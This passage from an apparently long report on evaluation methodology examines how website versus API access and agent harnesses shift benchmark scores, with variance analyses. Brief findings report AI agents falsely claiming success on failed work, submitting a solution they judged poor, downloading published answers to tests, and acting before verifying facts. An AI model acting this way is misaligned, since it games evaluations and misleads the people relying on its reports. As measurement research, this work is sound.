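The objection does not show that Claude's website was more accurate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 0.5% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) states that this share rose above 5% on Election Day and that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. These figures show how much the consumer product mattered to voters, but they do not measure how often its answers were right. An answer that links to an official website can still contain errors, such as a wrong date.

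The nonprofit's reply addresses the right point, because an equally high error rate on the website would mean that the missing safeguards made little difference. The strength of the reply depends on how many questions the researchers repeated there and whether they did so at about the same time. If they repeated 100 questions and again found a third of the answers wrong, the true error rate could be between about 24% and 43%. That would rule out safeguards strong enough to cut Claude's error rate to ChatGPT's one in ten, but not safeguards that prevent a quarter of the errors.

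Both sides could be right, since some safeguards may have been off and the website may have been about as inaccurate anyway. The ranking of products is less certain than the finding that many answers were wrong, because comparing Claude's API with another company's website mixes differences between products with differences between access routes. Gardner's summary does not list the access route for each product. It also combines refusals, errors and missing answers into one figure, 32% for voting questions in Spanish and 14% for the same questions in English. A company's decision not to answer and a failed request have very different causes, but researchers can often tell them apart only if they know which route the request took.

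### Realism and scale

Testing the product directly avoids doubt about what the API leaves out, but it is slower than testing through an API, where an evaluator can send many requests at once. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the websites or triggering their bot defenses. At that rate, one account running nonstop would need about six days to ask one chatbot all their questions five times. A single pass through the full versions of the six general benchmarks would take 24 days.

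Browser tests also break easily. Wang and colleagues needed six separate programs to operate the websites. Each program checked the page for signs that an answer was complete, so a redesign could stop it working. One website turned long pasted questions into file attachments, which would have changed the test without producing an error, so the researchers had the software type the questions instead. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated use of its website, even for research. Copying by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did, avoids automation but limits the sample to a few dozen conversations.

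A test on the website can still differ from ordinary use. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and search to make the comparison fair, but many people leave both on. A chatbot that can search might well beat the plain API on expert facts, which would reverse the gap in their table. Wang and colleagues also cite Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), who found that personalization could make answers to the same prompt differ between real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions and the API. A new account with default settings represents a first-time user better than someone who has used the product for a year.

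Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an endpoint that behaves as much like the chatbot as possible. OpenAI's chat endpoints were meant to do roughly that, but GPT-4o still behaved very differently through them than on the website. Evaluators would therefore have to test any such endpoint against the website.

Evaluators can already do a limited version of that check by running the full test through the API and, at the same time, a random sample of its questions through the product. Suppose they sample 200 questions, and one in ten is answered correctly on one route but not the other. The standard error of the gap in accuracy is then √(0.10/200), or about 2.2 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap as large as the 12-point average on AITA, but not the gaps of two or three points typical of the knowledge and reasoning tests.

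## How far can the software that runs an agent move its score?

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and the software that runs it, called a harness, controls what happens between those steps. Researchers measure the harness's effect by giving one model the same tasks in different harnesses. Reported gaps between working harnesses range from undetectable to 28 percentage points, and one badly connected harness lowered the score by more than 50 points.

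An agent's scores on familiar coding tasks often differ by 5 points or less between two competent harnesses. Larger gaps mostly come from faults, unequal tools, or a harness that does not suit the model.

### What a harness decides

The harness supplies the model's first instructions, which can contradict the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports such a conflict on AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark required a blank answer when an agent could not find the information, but the harness required an answer anyway, with a separate field set to "false". Some models therefore gave an explanation instead of a blank, which lowered their accuracy.

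The harness also determines which tools the model can use. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for software repair, provides only a command shell, while Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files. A strong model can often manage without the extra tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another. In both tests, the number of hard repairs Claude Opus 5 completed stayed within one of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45.

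Every step adds text to the conversation, which can exceed the model's context window, the most text the model can read at once. mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten the conversation, so the attempt ends when it exceeds the window. This happened in 11 of 45 attempts at the hard repairs with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code and OpenCode condense older messages and lost at most one attempt this way. The overflows lowered mini-SWE-agent's score only slightly, because most of them occurred on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed.

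When a step goes wrong, the harness can retry, continue or give up. On a larger set of 445 repairs, the output limit cut off Qwen3.8-27B's replies in 52 of Claude Code's attempts. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended on a cut-off reply. OpenCode does not do this, so 34 of its attempts ended on a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The 33 failures equal 7.4% of the tasks, so they could explain most of the gap if the model would otherwise have solved nearly all of them. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain that could be due to chance.

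The harness also decides when the work is finished. An agent stopped too late may exhaust its token budget, and one stopped too early may submit work that fails. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests harnesses that AI models wrote. The harness written by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol accepted three claims of success from the model MiniMax M3 for work that scored zero. In one case, the submitted code failed on a small matrix shape that the agent had never tried.

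In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured several of these parts separately. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent can run an existing program and has to write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. They started with mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time, then all of them together, and finally replaced it with a full commercial-style harness. The table shows the change in score, in points.

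| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add file tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Add helpers designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Add memory compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Add all components | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Replace with OpenCode | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Replace with Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The helpers are separate conversations with the model, used for tasks such as comparing the new program's output with the original's. Helpers with general software roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the score. Memory compression more than halved the text the models read, but Hu and colleagues suspect it also removed requirements the agents needed later. The agents took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression, so they may also have stopped too soon.

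A good harness can correct opposite mistakes, such as running the original program too often or too rarely. When rebuilding `jq`, a data-processing tool, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 45 times first and passed 75%.

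### Three ways to organize an agent

Suppose an agent has a spreadsheet with the names of 20 museums and must find out how many opened before 1950.

The simplest design, ReAct, is a loop. The model opens the spreadsheet, reads the names, searches for the first museum, reads the result and chooses its next action. It continues until it submits a number. If a search returns a different museum with the same name, the model has to detect the mistake by itself.

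A planner-executor harness first calls the model without tools and has it write a plan to list the museums, look up each opening date, count the early ones and return only a number. The harness then gives the plan to the same model in a new conversation, with tools, to carry out. The plan keeps the work in order, but the model wrote it before seeing the spreadsheet.

A planner-actor-rater harness has three roles. The planner lists the next few steps, and the actor carries them out and proposes an answer. The rater then accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, such as a museum missing from the answer, and the planner revises the plan. One model can play all three roles, but the rater may then share the actor's misunderstanding.

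METR uses ReAct and a more elaborate design called Triframe. In Triframe, before each action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several others rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action.

### A 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct, planner-executor and planner-actor-rater harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require searching, reading files and reasoning. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Five models attempted 139 questions, at two levels of difficulty, three times in each harness. The table shows the results for the harder level, excluding runs affected by a software defect. The last column shows the gap when those runs are counted as wrong.

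| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap (points) | Gap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The defect began when the software dropped older messages from long conversations, including some with web addresses. Claude's page-fetching tool then returned an error because the address was no longer in the conversation. Anthropic's own Python library did not recognize the error code. The harness sent the malformed record back with the next request, the API rejected it, and the attempt ended. Starace patched the library for the third round of attempts, but the problem still ended some runs early. It affected 314 runs, all with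 Claude models in the two harnesses with planners. Counting those runs as wrong lowered the better harnesses' scores but not ReAct's, which hid half of Opus's gap between harnesses.

The corrected figure may be slightly too high. Removing the affected runs is accurate only if they would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, but long conversations probably came from harder questions. If Opus had succeeded in only 56% of its affected planner-actor-rater runs, its rate with ReAct, the gap would be 23 points.

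The harnesses also had different tools. Starace used an existing ReAct harness unchanged, with a web browser that the model had to operate page by page. The other two had a web search tool and a text editor instead. Tools are part of a harness, so the 28-point gap is still a harness effect, but it doesn't show that planning caused the improvement. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, Opus's scores differed by only about 1 point and Sonnet's by about 3, but Haiku's full 26-point gap remained. Its rater checked the format of each answer as well as its content, which may help a weaker model more.

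Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although the pre-registration had specified that it would be on. A separate planning step may add less when a model already plans in its reasoning. In a small test by Liu and Han, switching off reasoning lowered the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not lower it in Claude Code or OpenCode.

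### Specialist harnesses and bad connections

Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses each built for a single benchmark with one general-purpose harness. On a small set of software repair tasks, the specialized harness scored higher for 11 of 12 model settings. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, it scored higher for 9 of 12. If the harnesses were equally good, the specialized one would score higher in at least 11 of 12 comparisons about 0.3% of the time by chance, and in at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

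In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.7% in the specialist Latch harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 38.4% in a basic harness. A specialist harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the field, so part of such a gain may come from that knowledge. This matters more when assessing what the model can do alone than when assessing what a skilled team could do with it.

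Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the harness the part of the setup that most affects a result. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own harness for this benchmark in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ for that reason alone. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the same page.

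The largest gap came from how an agent submitted its work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, to 350 software repair tasks. The scorer accepts only a patch of removed and added lines. GLM-5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter, which required it to write out the patch in its final message, where a wrong line number or missing line break could make the patch unusable. It solved 71.2% with the full adapter, which let it edit the files directly and used ordinary software to produce the patch from its changes.

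Both figures are averages of three runs. The paper's abstract gives 19.1% and 73.4%, apparently from an earlier experiment. The full adapter also changed the instructions and prepared the workspace differently, so the patch format may not explain the whole 52-point difference. But Zheng and colleagues identify unusable patches as the main problem with the minimal adapter, and fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply with the full one. An evaluator who published the 19% would therefore have understated programming ability, mainly because of a formatting problem.

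A faulty setup can also make a score too high. Zheng and colleagues found that some test environments still contained later versions of the code, including the correct repair. After they removed these versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. When Liu and Han gave agents web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one customer-service harness because its example conversations included questions from the test.

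### Small differences between working harnesses

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex outperform its simpler harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. It compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Many software engineers would expect Claude Code and Codex to do better, because Anthropic and OpenAI tuned them for their own models.

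Neither specialized harness, Claude Code or Codex, was clearly better than the one METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the time horizons, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other Claude and OpenAI models either.

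The reason may be that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a human to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report that offered further help, such as saving the changes, though there was no user to respond. In one run in Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens was probably not the reason, because when METR reran Opus in Claude Code with 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed.

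METR's test does not show that the harnesses are equally good. Time horizons have wide uncertainty ranges, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version for coding that might work better in Codex. METR thought this was plausible but doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon.

Liu and Han had more data for detecting small differences. They ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and tested four of the models on the set of 445 repairs. Across those four models, average scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, 8 were precise enough to rule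 out a difference of more than 5 points.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found similarly small gaps on 50 command-line tasks. They tested two models in the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48%, 50% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 38%, 46% and 46%. Chance could explain all of these gaps, though the 8-point one is borderline. The scores are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of failures lists only 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax M2.5, which is 34% rather than 38%.

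Vats and Golev also found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus (1.15 million against 28,000). The Goose figure is hard to believe, because at 48% solved and 18 turns per attempt it works out at about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool descriptions take up 800 tokens. Vats and Golev took the totals from the harnesses' own reports, and Goose probably counts only part of what it sends.

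Liu and Han counted new, stored and generated tokens separately when calculating costs, and found smaller differences. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest on hard repairs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report a ninefold cost difference between two harnesses on a web-browsing test, but the two runs also used different models.

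### Why some studies find large gaps and others small ones

The studies differ in how they treat faults. METR looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did unusually badly, read the transcripts, and corrected the scores where METR's own software had rejected right answers. This removed some of the problems that produce large gaps. Liu and Han counted a cut-off reply as part of the harness's performance. Both choices are reasonable, but METR's comes closer to comparing two designs, while Liu and Han's comes closer to measuring what a user gets after installing the software.

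The size of the gap also depends on how many harnesses are compared. METR compared two at a time, and Zheng and colleagues compared seven. The gap between the best and worst of seven will usually be larger, partly because a group of seven is more likely to include a poor one and partly because of chance. The largest gap Zheng and colleagues found was 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash.

The harness's effect also depends on the type of task. A typical repair in SWE-bench Verified changes a few lines in a few files, which a model with a shell can manage. ProgramBench can require tens of thousands of lines of new code, and Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent there by 8 to 9 points, even with strong models. The small gaps on SWE-bench Verified therefore do not show how much the harness matters for longer, less familiar work.

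A harness can also suit one model and not another. OpenCode was the weakest of Liu and Han's three harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard repairs and by less than 2 points on the larger set. In *Singularity-Bench*, the harness written by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435 when running GLM 5.3, compared with 0.094 for one written by a DeepSeek model. With MiniMax M3, the GPT-6.1 Sol harness scored 0.072 and the DeepSeek one 0.366. Each of these scores is an average over only five tasks, and two of the DeepSeek harness's runs with GLM 5.3 failed because a defect cut off tool calls.

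A model can score higher in an independent harness than in its developer's own. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 76.5% of tasks in DeepSeek's harness and 81.7% in the independent Hermes Agent.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Results from software repair suggest that this source of error shrinks as models improve, possibly because better models need less help. Hu and colleagues analyzed public SWE-bench Verified scores and found that the harness OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points.

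Claude 4 Sonnet gained less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands, partly because it had fewer failures to fix. But the switch also reduced its failures by a smaller percentage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47.2% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and OpenHands reduced its failures by 29%. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 35.1%, and OpenHands reduced its failures by 16%.

Hu and colleagues' own experiments on 300 harder repairs gave less clear results. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and only 0.6 points for the strongest. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically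 on repair tasks, which would make the models less dependent on a harness for repairs than for other work.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but rejected the prediction because Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder GAIA questions. The unequal tools weaken that conclusion. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. The pattern is less clear for other companies' models, with gaps of 11 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5.

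*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.225 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.188 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.120 |
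| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.758 | 0.797 | 0.089 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 | 0.064 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.801 | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 | 0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 | 0.009 |

Opus 4.8 has the highest score and the largest gap between harnesses, while GPT-5.5, also a strong model, has one of the smallest gaps. These two results are mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Both Claude models did worst in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models. The cause may be a mismatch between a model's training and the tools it receives, which damaged tool calls in Ronacher's tests, but PolyWorkBench did not isolate this effect.

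These gaps are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. Each score comes from the best of three runs, so it doesn't show how often a combination did badly. When PolyWorkBench instead takes the best of three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8's gap falls from 0.225 to 0.141. GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code is the same by either method, which would mean that neither of the other two runs beat the best run on any of the 67 tasks. That is unlikely unless those two runs largely failed. GLM-5.1's gap is tiny here, but harnesses can still affect its score, since Zheng and colleagues reported a 12.5-point spread for it across five harnesses on software repairs.

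Changing the harness affected Opus 4.7's score much more than GPT-5.5's in both the GAIA and the PolyWorkBench experiments. This could reflect how the two companies train their models, but it does not hold for every Claude model and task, since Opus 5.5's score varied by only 2 points across three harnesses on software repairs. An evaluator therefore cannot use a model's strength, or its results on another kind of task, to predict how much a different harness would change its score.

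## How much of the variation in scores comes from the model, and how much from the setup?

Comparing one model in two harnesses shows how much its score can change. To find out whether the harness matters more than the choice of model, researchers run several models in several harnesses and estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each. The model usually accounts for the largest share. The setup accounts for less, but it can still double the margin of error that an evaluator would calculate from the number of test questions alone.

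### Dividing up the variation

The usual method treats each score as a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run noise.

The model effect is the gap between a model's average score across all harnesses and the overall mean. The harness effect is the gap between a harness's average score across all models and that same mean. The interaction is the extra gain or loss when a harness suits a particular model unusually well or badly. Run-to-run noise is the difference between repeated runs of the same model and harness.

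In an invented example, two models take the same test in two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Average | 65 | 53 | 59 |

The overall mean is 59, so the model effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the harness effects are +6 and −6. Adding the effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 59 + 1 + 6 = 66 for model A in harness 1. The actual score was 70, so the interaction for that pair is +4. The interaction for each of the other three pairs is either +4 or −4.

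The variance shares come from squaring each effect and adding up the squares over the four scores. The model contributes 4 × 1² = 4, the harness 4 × 6² = 144 and the interaction 4 × 4² = 64, for a total of 212. The shares are 2% for the model, 68% for the harness and 30% for the interaction. The interaction also reverses the ranking, since A leads by 10 points in harness 1 and B leads by 6 in harness 2. With only one run per model-harness pair, any run-to-run noise would be counted as part of the interaction.

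Each factor's share of the variance depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose model B scored 20 and 16 instead of 60 and 56. Changing the harness would still move each model's score by as many points as before, but the share due to the choice of model would rise from 2% to 89%.

### Medical tasks in five harnesses

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, repeating each combination three times for a total of 8,025 attempts. They hosted every model themselves with the same serving software, so differences between providers could not affect the results. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. These shares differed greatly between the four kinds of task.

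| Task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital work in a web browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |

The harness mattered most for the patient histories, which were too long for the models to read at once. In the data workflows, rerunning the same model-harness pair caused more variation than changing the model. No pair completed more than about a tenth of those 28 tasks, so one lucky success, worth 3.6 points, could noticeably change a score.

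Some of the interaction is probably also noise. Each model-harness pair's average comes from only three runs, and any random variation left in that average counts as interaction. With five models, five harnesses and three runs per pair, noise alone would produce an interaction share about a third as large as the rerun share. That would explain about half of the average interaction, and nearly all of the interaction in the data workflows.

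On the calculations and patient histories, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points on the questions the model answered in every harness. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points. For example, the ZeroClaw harness running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

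The marking rule affected these results too. About one in six answers appeared only in the agent's final message, not in the file where the task asked for it. Wang and colleagues accepted answers in either place. If they had read only the file, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B's scores on the patient histories would have fallen from 55–71%, depending on the harness, to 20–43%.

### Changing the harness or running it again

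Two runs of the same agent rarely give the same score, so part of any gap between two harnesses may be luck. Liu and Han measured this by counting flips, tasks that an agent passes in one run and fails in another. On 45 hard software repair tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness flipped a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

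Results can change by chance whenever a task is run again, with or without a new harness, so changing the harness should alter at least as many results as a simple rerun. It altered no more, so the harness itself probably made little difference to most of these repairs. The agents' edits support this. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts changed exactly the same files, pairs of attempts scored 0.80 for simple reruns, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed.

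Liu and Han also checked whether some tasks reliably suited one harness. For two Qwen models, they looked at tasks where, in each of two runs, only one of a pair of harnesses succeeded. The same harness succeeded both times on 5 of these tasks, and the successful harness changed on the other 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such tasks.

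A single run can therefore mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier repairs, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in one run. In the next, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator using 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

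Rerunning the same model in the same setup can change its score, especially on a small test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores from ten identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could differ by up to 6 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used only 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks, or 27 points, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness changed its score by two tasks, from 73% to 87%.

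These results do not mean that harness effects are always noise, since chance cannot easily explain OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B.

A model can also score about the same in two harnesses but succeed on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents check the necessary facts before doing something consequential, such as issuing a refund. Qwen3.8-Flash completed 62.1% of 570 interactive cases in Qwen Code, its developer's harness, and 59.3% in Inspect, a general evaluation framework. If a case counts as a success when at least two of three runs succeeded, the model succeeded in only one of the two harnesses on 134 cases (23.5%). It succeeded only in Qwen Code on 75 of these and only in Inspect on 59, so most of the differences canceled out, leaving a gap of 16 cases.

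Luck probably explains little of this disagreement, since scores for the study's ten pairs of model and harness typically varied by only about 0.4 points between runs. If luck affects each case independently, two runs of the same pair would disagree on only about 2% of cases, or a dozen of the 570. The results may differ from those for software repair because of the marking rules. SWE-bench checks only the finished code, while Lin and colleagues also failed an agent for acting before it had checked a required fact, and a harness's instructions can easily change whether an agent checks first.

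A model can also behave differently in two setups while failing at a similar rate. On tasks that called for a single action, GLM-5.2 failed 68% of cases in its developer's harness, ZCode, and 69% in Inspect. Nearly all the ZCode failures came from acting too early, whereas in Inspect the model acted too early in 29% of cases and never acted in 37%. An evaluator worried about agents taking unjustified actions would draw different conclusions from the two setups.

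### Variation from the test machine

The computer an agent works on is also part of the setup. If every run uses identical machines, they affect every score equally and cannot show up in the variance shares. If one harness runs on faster machines than another, the advantage is counted as part of the harness's effect.

The amount of memory on the test machine may affect scores. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded coding agents' memory use and found that 98.5% of sudden rises occurred during tool calls, such as running a test suite or installing software. A call could raise memory use from about 200 megabytes to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes before it fell again. A machine with plenty of memory for average use could therefore run out during a peak. If the system then stops the test or the agent, the scorer may record a failure unrelated to the quality of the code.

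Two evaluators who report the same memory limit may not have tested under the same conditions. *AOS-Bench* (2026) recorded a limit of 8 gibibytes for each agent's environment but did not enforce it, and some agents used more. The prompt also stated how much memory the model had, so changing the limit would require changing the prompt.

Speed can affect scores when tasks have time limits. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench, a set of timed tasks in a computer terminal, on identical machines with at most four agents on each. It also used a faster tier of the model service throughout, but did not measure how much this affected the scores.

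Other tests suggest that extra time can let many more agents finish without changing their scores much. On the clinical calculations, Wang and colleagues found that answer rates differed between the best and worst harnesses by an average of 49 points after 15 minutes and 29 points after an hour. The gap in scores stayed at 4 or 5 points, probably because most answers earned little credit. Liu and Han gave OpenCode more time on the hard repairs, which removed every timeout but changed the number of successes by only one.

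### Why some analyses give the harness a larger share

Unlike the medical study, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in *Just a Wrapper?* that harnesses explained more of the variation in their data than models did. They took results for 18 models from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard and converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

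Predictions based on the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's price explained about 52% of the variation in the logits, after an adjustment for the number of factors. Adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

Stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for price probably removed part of the difference between models. The result is therefore about performance at a given cost, where harnesses can make a very large difference. In some cases, a specialist harness matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. But the result does not show that changing the harness usually affects accuracy more than changing the model.

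Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed data from the same leaderboard without controlling for price. They estimated a probability of about 50% that scores varied more between models than between harnesses. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, too few to estimate the variation between harnesses precisely.

Another weakness of public leaderboards is that many models appear in only one harness. If a model and a harness appear only together, nobody can tell which of them produced a high score. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified, where 93 of the 111 models appeared in a single harness. The pair column below includes the interaction between model and harness, noise, and any unrecorded differences between runs.

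| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, only models and harnesses with several partners | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The smaller SWE-bench sample separates models from harnesses much better, but it has only ten of each, so the harness's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench figures are more precise, with a range of 4% to 14% for the harness. Bulut had to remove two SWE-bench runs whose files wrongly marked all or most tasks as failures. Keeping them would have made the variance for pairs more than five times as large.

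Even in a carefully controlled experiment, the choice of models to test can change whether the model or the harness accounts for more of the variance. In the medical study's patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues found that changing the harness caused 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when they included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when they included only three. They contrast this with *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which reported a ratio of 7.8 for three leading models in three configurations of one harness. If leading models have similar scores, differences between them explain little of the variation. Adding another factor also changes the shares. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance on safety tests.

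An evaluator should therefore not apply a published percentage to a different group of models. The harness effect in points is more useful, because it does not automatically shrink when someone adds a very weak model to the sample. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which Liu and Han cite, reports its results in points. With the model fixed, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses. With the harness fixed, they spanned 16.8 points across twelve models. Most of these scores came from single runs, so both ranges partly reflect chance.

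### The margin of error in an audit

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on 250 tasks in one harness, and it solves 65% of them. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 250), or about 3 percentage points, which covers both the choice of tasks and the luck of a single run. Suppose also that the model's true scores in other reasonable setups have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

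√(3² + 5²) = √34 ≈ 5.8 points.

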